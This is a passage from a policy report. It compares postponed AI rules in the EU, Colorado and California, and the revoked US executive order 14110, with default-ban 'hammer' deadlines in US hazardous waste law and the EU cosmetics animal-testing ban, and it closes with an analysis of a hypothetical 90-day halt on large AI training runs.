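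The Commission also wrote that the proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it altered neither the systems covered nor the requirements for them. This is unconvincing, because the requirements are meant to catch problems such as a biased hiring tool before they hurt someone, and a requirement that starts in December 2027 does not protect a person the tool rejects early that year. Existing discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but they mostly help people after the harm, and only those who find out about it.

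EU AI Act Kit reports that civil society groups, including EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, published objections to the delay. The main arguments it lists against postponement are 16 more months of weak protection from discrimination in hiring and policing, the precedent for other EU laws, and unfairness to companies that had prepared early. That unfairness may do the most lasting damage. If companies learn that an EU deadline will probably move, fewer of them will prepare for the next one, and their lack of preparation will then become an argument for moving it.

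Some critics thought the Omnibus did too little for business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus left this problem in place. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

She is right about the core of the law. For most high-risk systems, the requirements in December 2027 will be those the EU adopted in 2024, so a company that found them unworkable in 2024 will still find them unworkable. Her word "itself" is also well chosen, since the Commission was late with its own guidelines and chose not to write common specifications. But "cosmetic" goes too far, because the carve-out for machinery, the narrower definition of a safety component and the two bans all change what companies must do.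 A delay is also worthwhile if somebody uses the time. This one will have served its stated purpose only if companies have a full set of standards well before December 2027.

Both sides paid too little attention to the alternatives. The Commission did no impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But the EU had at least one other option, which was to start the high-risk duties on time and postpone only the fines until standards were ready, much as it had done for general-purpose models. Companies would then have had to make an honest attempt to comply, and new products would not have qualified for the Article 111 exemption. However, some companies would have ignored duties that carried no penalties, and cautious ones might still have kept products off the market. It is not obvious which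 option is better, so the comparison was worth making.

### The risk of a second postponement

The regulation contains no procedure for moving the dates again, so another delay would need another law. The first delay was meant to allow time for standards and guidelines, but these are still mostly unfinished.

The first postponement took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, even though both legislators supported it and faced a deadline. At the same speed, the Commission would have to propose a second one by about 27 March 2027 to move the December deadline in time, months before anyone will know whether the standards on bias and data quality will be ready. The Commission may therefore have to either propose a delay that turns out to be unnecessary or risk discovering too late that companies needed one. A faster procedure is possible, particularly for a bill that changes only a date,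 but the dispute over machinery showed how easily other demands can be added to an urgent law.

Products may also face a shortage of assessors. Organisations that already certify goods under EU product safety laws may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, six months before the Annex I duties begin. Organisations without a separate designation under the AI Act by then will have to stop these assessments just when manufacturers need them most. If too few have it, manufacturers will again be able to argue that, through no fault of their own, they cannot comply with the law.

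After the refusals of 2025, a denial from the Commission would not settle whether it will move the deadlines again. The date of any new proposal and any decision to start drafting common specifications will be better evidence of its intentions than its statements to the press. It would need those specifications to keep the December 2027 deadline without a full set of standards.

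## United States: Colorado's delayed AI law and a revoked federal order

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. It postponed the law in August 2025, nearly three months before the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's. The state then repealed the law in May 2026, before any company had to comply. At the federal level, agencies met most of the early deadlines in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

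### What Colorado's AI Act required

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The Act classed AI systems as "high-risk" if they made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people. These included decisions about jobs, housing, college admission and medical care, so the Act covered largely the same uses as Annex III of the EU's law. Like the EU's law, it did not restrict training.

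The Act required yearly impact assessments and required developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. For example, a letting agency that used software to score prospective tenants would have had to check every year whether the software treated some groups unfairly. The software's developer would also have had to take reasonable care and supply documentation.

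### The move to June 2026

Polis signed the Act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the Act. Legislators tried and failed to amend it during their regular session in 2025, then took it up again in a special session that August. Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), an entry in a database of state bills, records that a senator introduced SB25B-004 on 25 August, both chambers had passed it by the next day, and Polis signed it on 28 August. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

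As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* postpones the Act's duties from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Its title still includes the phrase "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems", which is left over from a more ambitious first draft.

Unlike the EU, Colorado could not point to missing standards as a reason for delay, because its Act did not depend on them. The Act also left the state's attorney general free to decide whether to write detailed rules. The five-month delay gave companies more time to prepare and gave legislators another chance to rewrite the Act, since it moved the effective date from a few weeks into the 2026 session to almost seven weeks after the session ended.

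### The lawsuit and the repeal

In April 2026 xAI challenged the Act in federal court on constitutional grounds. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April, and the US Department of Justice later joined the case against the state, according to Enterprise DNA, a data-training company. On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the Act and replaced it with a narrower law. The table draws on ArentFox Schiff's account and a comparison of the two laws in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

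| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Tools covered | Those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one | Those that "materially influence" one |
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | Required | Not required |
| Detailed rules from the attorney general | Optional | Mandatory |
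| Liability | Joint: each company can be liable for the whole harm | By share of fault; developers answer only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to |

The new law still requires companies to keep records and disclose their use of automated tools, and it gives consumers some rights over the resulting decisions. But it removes the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. For example, the law no longer requires a letting agency to check each year whether its scoring software is fair.

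Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the change a "last-minute overhaul", while CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the bill as years in the making. Both descriptions are fair, since Polis signed the bill 47 days before the Act was due to start, but legislators had been trying to revise the Act since 2024. The lawsuit probably added urgency to negotiations already well advanced.

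Industry's main complaint was cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected the Act to drive companies away from Colorado. Because the Act never applied, nobody will find out whether they were right, or whether the yearly assessments would have caught much discrimination. Other groups wanted stronger consumer protection. EPIC described the new bill as repealing "significant portions" of the Act and delaying the rest.

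Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the new law to wider worries about overregulation. Those worries led to a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the changes. Goodwin cites the EU's agreement to delay its rules as one sign of the same worries. That agreement is very unlikely to have shaped the bill because it came a week before Polis signed, though the Commission's proposal had been public since November.

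The federal government had also been pressing states not to regulate AI. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but his agencies were late in carrying it out. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that three steps due on 11 March were still unfinished or unannounced six weeks later. One was guidance from the Federal Trade Commission on when federal consumer law could override state AI laws. Other states were not deterred, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Federal pressure therefore cannot explain the repeal by itself, and Colorado's governor had doubted the Act from the day he signed it.

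### What is in force in Colorado

As of early December 2026, neither Colorado's 2024 Act nor its replacement is in force. The 2024 Act will never take effect, and the replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

When Colorado's new AI law takes effect, companies may owe duties that nobody can enforce. Only the attorney general can bring cases under the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in October. The attorney general kept working on the detailed rules anyway and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, 67 days before the law was due to start.

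Business groups from technology, banking and other industries have already objected that they have too little time to implement the rules (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). They have a point, since a company cannot prepare fully for rules that are still in draft. The legislature made the rules mandatory, so the law now depends on them as the EU's high-risk duties depend on standards, and that dependence can be used to argue for another delay.

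### California's seven-month delay

California also postponed an AI law in 2025. Its delay was two months longer than Colorado's, but the state did not change the new date again. The California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must offer a free tool that lets people check whether the company's system created or altered an image, video or audio clip. They must also provide for visible and machine-readable labels on such content.

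California's AI Transparency Act was to start on 1 January 2026. On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 853, which moved the date to 2 August 2026. According to the legal site LexBlog, the delay was meant to match the EU's AI Act, whose labelling duties were due to start that day. AB 853 also extended the law to large online platforms from January 2027 (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025) and, later, to makers of cameras and other recording devices.

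The first duties began on 2 August, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms. (A state senate announcement gives 1 August, but the statute sets 2 August.) California kept that date even though the EU had by then given existing systems until December to comply with its own marking rule.

The length of a delay was evidently a poor predictor of what happened next. Colorado's legislators changed the date because they could not agree on what the law should require, and they were still arguing about it when the next session began. California's legislators had a specific reason for choosing 2 August and added duties in the same bill, which suggests that they meant to keep the law. SB 942 was also easier to comply with. Labelling a picture is a narrower task than showing that a hiring tool is fair, and companies selling in Europe would soon have to do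 something similar there.

### The deadlines in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It contained 150 requirements for federal agencies, many with deadlines, according to a count by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Agencies had to write safety guidelines, assess risks to infrastructure, hire AI specialists and require reports from developers.

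The White House said that agencies met every deadline, and a year after the order its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported more than one hundred actions completed "on schedule". Stanford researchers tested earlier claims of this kind by looking for public evidence other than the White House's own fact sheets, and published their results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) and *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a smaller check in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements*.

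| Who counted | Requirements checked | Confirmed done | In progress | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 21 due within 90 days | 11 (52%) | 8 | 2 |
| Stanford HAI | 69 due within 180 days | 49 (71%) | 11 | 9 |
| GAO | 13 selected, due by the end of March 2024 | 13 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

Stanford's figures probably undercount what agencies did. The researchers could not confirm work that an agency had kept private, sometimes for good reason. For example, the Department of Homeland Security did not publish its assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, which could have helped an attacker. Stanford also marked tasks that required continuing work as "in progress". GAO's perfect score, by contrast, covers only management and hiring tasks with clear instructions, so it is weak evidence of progress on the harder safety work. Stanford last updated its record in June 2024,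 so its count does not cover the full year in the White House's claim.

Even the lowest of these figures is far better than the EU's record on standards. The order gave each task to a named agency that answered to the president, whereas the EU depended on private committees and 27 governments. Many of the tasks were also modest, such as publishing guidance or setting up a task force.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, whose title calls the orders it rescinds "harmful". The agencies' punctuality did not protect the order, because his administration objected to what they had been told to do. The budget office had already issued a government-wide policy requiring safeguards when agencies use AI in ways that could affect people's rights or safety. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* records that this policy has since been rescinded too.

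### The reporting duty for large training runs

Section 4.2 was the part of the order closest to a control on training. It told the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters. The government would learn of training runs in advance but gained no power to stop them.

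Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ calculations a second and had fast enough connections between its machines. At that speed, it would reach 10²⁶ calculations in about 11.6 days, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40% of the theoretical maximum. Reports filed after training would therefore often have arrived too late to be of much use, so it mattered that the order also covered planned training.

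The Commerce Department had until 28 January 2024 to impose the reporting duty. Two days earlier, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the department was surveying the companies using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. The White House declared the task complete. Stanford HAI marked it as in progress, partly because Commerce had not said which companies had to report. By October, according to the White House, companies had reported training plans, test results and large computing clusters.

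A survey made under an executive order can easily be ended, and Commerce tried to replace it with a regulation. On 11 September 2024 it proposed requiring developers to report each quarter on their plans for the following six months and to answer follow-up questions from officials (Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*). Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. Trump took office four months after the proposal and revoked the instruction behind both the survey and the proposal. Another order that January required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). There seems to be no public notice of how or when the survey ended.

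Commerce had met its January deadline by choosing the quickest method. A final regulation would have taken longer but been harder to undo, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal, invite comments and give reasons. The order set a date for the reports to start but no deadline for a regulation requiring them.

Trump signed a new order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It focuses on hacking abilities and asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with certain new models before releasing them to other trusted partners. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause saying the order must not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some people involved wanted a mandatory framework, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, successfully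 argued against it.

The new order also sets short deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists five tasks due by 2 July and three by 1 August, including a process for deciding which models are covered. It warns that the voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The old duty was mandatory and applied while companies were still planning to train a model, whereas the new framework concerns models that are nearly ready for release.

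## Bans that take effect by default: hazardous waste and animal testing

Lawmakers in the EU and Colorado postponed their high-risk AI duties before any company had to comply with them. Under two older laws, a ban was set to take effect when a deadline passed. In 1984 the United States threatened to ban the burial of hazardous waste, which forced its environmental regulator to write overdue rules. The EU banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, postponed the ban three times, and let it take full effect in 2013 even though some replacement tests were still missing.

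### The hammer in the 1984 waste law

Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1976 to regulate hazardous waste within 18 months. The agency issued the main rules between 1980 and 1982, under court order, according to *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991), a guide to the waste law by an EPA lawyer. In November 1984 a distrustful Congress amended the law and set 76 new deadlines. Eight came with a "hammer", a strict rule in the statute that takes effect automatically if the agency misses the date.

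The most important default bans, or "hammers", concerned land disposal, which includes landfills, waste ponds and injection wells. The U.S. Code sets a date for each group of wastes by which EPA had to issue treatment standards. These standards say how far a company must reduce a waste's toxicity or which method it must use. Companies that met the standard could bury what was left. If EPA issued no standard by the deadline, the full ban applied even to waste that a company had treated well. Congress also banned storing such waste, except to collect enough of it for treatment, so companies could not stockpile it while they waited for the rules.

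| Wastes | Deadline | If EPA set no standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Full ban | Standards issued on 7 November |
| Liquids containing cyanide, heavy metals or strong acid, and some other wastes | 8 July 1987 | Full ban | Standards issued on 8 July |
| The most hazardous third of the remaining listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Restrictions | Standards for only some of them |
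| The next third | 8 June 1989 | Restrictions | Standards for only some of them |
| All other wastes covered in 1984 | 8 May 1990 | Full ban, including on leftovers from the two groups above | Standards issued on 8 May |

The restrictions in the middle rows became known as the "soft hammer". They still let a company use a landfill or pond if the site had two liners, a system for collecting leaks and groundwater monitoring, and the company certified that it had no practical way to treat the waste.

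EPA met the final deadline for its treatment standards, when the penalty for missing it would have stopped disposal, but missed some earlier ones, when the penalty let disposal continue. EPA (1989) sets standards for some wastes that the agency had left to the soft hammer the year before, and its last rule, EPA (1990), still had to cover other such wastes. Hill's statement that EPA issued all its treatment standards on time is therefore true only of the final deadline.

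### How the hammers compared with ordinary deadlines

GAO's *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988) counted the deadlines that had passed by April 1988.

| | Deadlines passed | Completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hammer | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Without a hammer | 62 | 24 | 39% |

EPA completed three of the four hammer tasks on time, one a week early, one a day early and one on the deadline. For the fourth, it had to decide 150 petitions from companies that wanted their waste exempted from the rules, and it decided 147 in time. The companies behind the other three automatically lost their temporary exemptions. The 39% figure also makes EPA's record look better than it was, because GAO counted work that EPA had finished late. For example, a report on wastewater lagoons was due in November 1987 and came out in December.

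Four deadlines are too few for a reliable rate, and Congress had presumably put hammers on the tasks it cared about most. Wastes that EPA added to its list after 1984 offer a cleaner comparison. The agency had six months to set treatment standards for each, but Congress attached no hammer. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* records that the agency missed this requirement, that the Environmental Defense Fund sued, and that EPA agreed to a court-supervised schedule. It was still issuing the resulting rules in 1998. Because the same agency was writing the same kind of standard in both cases, the hammer probably explains much of the difference in timing.

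Meeting these deadlines delayed other work. The former head of EPA's waste office told GAO that she lacked the staff to meet every deadline and had to choose. Cleaning up leaking waste sites was put off because it had no deadline. EPA estimated that about 2,500 sites might need cleaning up, and GAO warned that the job could take until 2025, while contamination might be getting worse. GAO concluded that measurable goals and a long-term plan would be better than more deadlines and hammers, although this approach relied on EPA, which had been late for a decade, to hold itself to its own goals.

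### The exits Congress left open

Congress let EPA postpone a ban nationwide for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste. A single company could get one more year, renewable once, if it had a binding contract to build or obtain the capacity and could not finish in time for reasons beyond its control. A ban due in May 1990 could be delayed until May 1994 at the latest. In the meantime, the company could use only landfills and ponds that met the stricter design rules. A company could also avoid the treatment standards by showing, to a reasonable degree of certainty, that nothing hazardous would leave the disposal site while the waste remained dangerous.

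EPA used the national variance in its last rule, which required companies to comply by 8 August 1990 if treatment capacity existed and by May 1992 if it did not (EPA, 1990). EPA estimated that the rule would cost $350 million to $440 million a year. Unlike most of the escape clauses in AI companies' policies, each of these variances had a fixed limit, a condition that outsiders could check and a minimum level of protection while it lasted.

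The hammer made EPA finish the rule by the final day, but a court later rejected part of it. Chemical Waste Management, a disposal company, had challenged the rule, and the court ruled that removing a waste's hazardous property, such as corrosiveness, was not enough if other dangerous substances might remain. In 1996 Congress changed the law to restore EPA's earlier approach for some wastewater, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1996).

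### The EU's ban on cosmetics tested on animals

The EU first passed its ban in a 1993 directive. From 1 January 1998, the directive was due to stop companies from selling cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals after that date to satisfy EU cosmetics law. But it required the European Commission to postpone the ban by at least two years if scientists had not validated enough alternative tests. The Commission could do this through a committee of national officials, without a new law.

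| Law | Date set for the sales ban | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Directive of 1993 | 1 January 1998 | The Commission postponed it in 1997 |
| Commission directive of 1997 | 30 June 2000 | The Commission postponed it that month |
| Commission directive of 2000 | 30 June 2002 | The date passed while legislators were negotiating a replacement |
| Directive of 2003 | 11 March 2009 for most kinds of test | Held |
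| Directive of 2003 | 11 March 2013 for the most difficult kinds | Held |

The 2013 date applied to tests for the effects of repeated doses, harm to reproduction, and how the body absorbs and processes a substance. These tests track effects on the whole body over time, so they are hard to replace with tests on cells in a dish. In 2011 the Commission reported that full replacements would not be ready by the deadline. Under the 2003 directive it was supposed to propose legislation in response, but in March 2013 it announced that it would not do so, and the ban took effect.

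The main legal change was in who had to act to postpone the ban. The 1993 directive let officials postpone it if the science was late. Under the 2003 directive, only Parliament and the Council could change the date, and they needed a Commission proposal to vote on. The Commission made none, so the ban took effect.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI Act's original dates also applied unless legislators changed them, and legislators did change them. The Commission asked for that delay, but it did not ask to delay the animal testing ban in 2013, when the ban had become fairly easy to keep. Animal testing for cosmetics had been illegal inside the EU since 2009, so the last stage mainly affected tests done abroad. Companies could also go on selling ingredients they had tested on animals before the deadline, so they lost some possible new ingredients but kept their existing products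 on sale. The missing tests did not put consumers at greater risk, because companies could not sell a new ingredient without showing it was safe.

A law with a different purpose can partly undo a ban. In 2023 the EU's General Court held that, despite the ban on animal testing for cosmetics, the EU's general chemicals law can require animal tests even for ingredients used only in cosmetics, for example to protect factory workers.

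### What research on agency deadlines has found

American agencies routinely miss deadlines. Mastrodimos (2023) reports more than 1,400 missed statutory deadlines but not the number met, so the failure rate is unknown. In a narrower count, GAO found that agencies missed 35 of the 62 deadlines that had passed by September 1988 under a law on cleaning up abandoned waste sites. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's Shocking Record of Failure on Statutory Deadlines Raises Serious Questions* (2013) found that EPA was late with 196 of 200 rules in three air pollution programmes, by 5.7 years on average. The institute campaigns against regulation, but lateness is easy to check. Bertelli and Doherty (2019) point out in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that some required rules never appear.

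The loss of quality from deadlines is harder to measure. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, argue that scholars had paid surprisingly little attention to control over the timing of agencies' work. Their article examines how deadlines relate to agencies' speed, their procedures and the extent of public participation. The last two are sensible places to look for lost quality, because an agency in a hurry can save time by consulting fewer people. The Heritage Foundation's *Food Safety Rules* (2013) claims that tight deadlines in a food safety law "made informed rulemaking impossible". The conservative think tank was arguing against the rules, and the regulator had missed several of those deadlines anyway, so haste alone was probably not to blame.

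Ordinary deadlines rely on lawsuits, in which somebody asks a court to order a late agency to act. GAO's *Environmental Litigation* reports that, according to air quality officials, such suits affect when and in what order EPA issues its rules, but not which rules it issues. Sylvester (2024) prefers court enforcement to hammers, which take effect by default when an agency misses a deadline.

Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, takes the opposite view, arguing that a hammer also changes what companies want. He compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending rules that would apply automatically if the regulator did not issue its own within 18 months. Lenders supplied data, won some changes and did not sue, because overturning the regulator's rules could have left them with stricter ones. For the fees that merchants pay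 on debit card purchases, Congress set no default cap. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents but settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. Lipton suggests it may have done so because it feared a lawsuit from the banks, which would have left no cap if the banks had won. A court struck down the rule in 2025, and the case is on appeal.

Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and mortgage lenders were poorly placed to resist after the 2008 crash. But the reasoning about incentives is persuasive, because a party has reason to delay if it likes the default and to help the regulator finish if it doesn't. Lipton acknowledges that hammers can also pull staff from other work and impose a rigid timetable.

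### A 90-day clause for AI training

A law could require a developer to stop training a model when the run reaches 10²⁷ calculations, and let it resume only if the regulator approves its safeguards within 90 days. If the regulator does nothing, training stays stopped. The opposite version would let the developer resume after 90 days unless the regulator had objected.

Suppose a developer stops on 1 March and applies the same day, so the 90 days end on 30 May. The regulator needs 60 days to test the safeguards once it has all the documents, but the developer takes 40 days to supply them, so the tests will end on day 100, ten days too late. Under the strict clause, the developer has missed its chance and is still stopped, while under the opposite clause it resumes on day 90 with the tests unfinished. If its idle computers cost $5 million a day (an invented figure), the delay in supplying documents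 is very expensive under the strict clause. The opposite clause limits the cost of the stop to $450 million, and the delay may spare the developer a refusal.

| | If silence keeps training stopped | If silence lets training resume |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Loses from delay, so it has a reason to send complete evidence early | Gains if the regulator runs out of time |
| The regulator | Can refuse without giving reasons, simply by waiting | Must finish in time or lose the chance to object |
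| Rivals that are still training | Gain from every extra day | Gain for 90 days at most |
| Opponents of the model | Gain from lawsuits that slow an approval | Must persuade the regulator or a court before day 90 |

The strict default also discourages some lawsuits. A developer that dislikes the conditions of an approval could ask a court to strike the approval down, but if it won, it would have to stop training again. It could still challenge the law itself, as xAI did in Colorado.

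The strict clause puts less pressure on the regulator to decide on time than the waste law put on EPA. The threatened ban on land disposal would have disrupted much of American industry, and EPA would have taken the blame. Halting one model hurts one developer, so a cautious or understaffed regulator might be content to let the 90 days run out. The words "within 90 days" make this worse, because an approval on day 91 would have no effect. It would be better to keep training stopped until the regulator approves, require a reasoned answer by day 90, and let a court order one if it is late. That would combine Lipton's default with the court enforcement that Sylvester favours.

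### What could still undo the clause

Legislators could amend a default halt. The EU took 250 days to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems, so a 90-day halt would end before a law on that timetable could pass. But Colorado's legislature passed its delay in less than a week, and the governor signed it two days later. A halt with no end date would also give the developer time to lobby. The cosmetics ban took effect on schedule in 2013 partly because the body that could have proposed a delay chose not to, and a government worried about falling behind in AI might choose differently.

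The threshold is easier to evade than the ban. Waste companies could add water until a waste no longer tested as hazardous, so EPA forbade dilution as a substitute for treatment. Similarly, a developer could end one run at 0.9 × 10²⁷ calculations and start a "new" run from the same weights, so the law would have to count related runs together. It would also have to account for better training methods. If these halved the computation needed for a given ability, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ calculations today would need only 5 × 10²⁶, and the clause would not apply to it.

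A regulator under pressure might also approve weak safeguards. EPA finished three of its land disposal rules on the last permitted day or the day before, which suggests that a deadline with a severe default produces a decision just in time and leaves little time to reconsider it. EPA can correct a poor treatment standard after a court case, but by the time a regulator corrects poor safeguards, a model trained under them may already have been stolen. Letting the regulator stop the training run again if new evidence appears would reduce this danger.

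Rivals outside the law's jurisdiction are the hardest problem. The cosmetics ban reaches foreign companies because it applies to sales. In 2016 the EU's highest court confirmed that it covers animal tests done abroad if a company relies on the results to sell in the EU. A country could likewise ban the sale of AI models trained without approved safeguards, so that its own developers would not lose their home market to less careful competitors. But a sales ban does nothing about a foreign model that is stolen or escapes its developer's control. Domestic developers could also cite foreign rivals to argue for an exception like the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework.

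### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

EPA could always prevent the waste ban by writing a rule, and it knew roughly what to write. It based its standards on the best treatment already shown to work, which for many wastes was incineration. No one has a comparable proven method for making the most capable AI models safe, because alignment is still unsolved. A strict deadline can make an agency publish standards based on known methods, but it cannot ensure that researchers discover a new method in time.

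The triggers differ as well. A laboratory can measure the cyanide in a liquid, and EPA kept a list of hundreds of specific wastes. Computation is also fairly easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Tests of dangerous abilities are more direct, but their results are often ambiguous.

The cosmetics ban is more like an AI halt in one respect, because it took effect while the science was unfinished. But companies lost access to only some new ingredients, and most could rely on their existing ones for years. A leading AI developer depends on its next model, because customers can switch to a competitor's better one within months.

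The waste law's complete ban also hardly ever took effect. EPA met the deadlines that carried it, so Congress never saw factories run out of legal places to put their waste. The threat worked because EPA could avert the ban. If safeguards for a powerful model took two years to develop, an AI halt would have to last that long, and experience with the waste law is no evidence that legislators would tolerate it.
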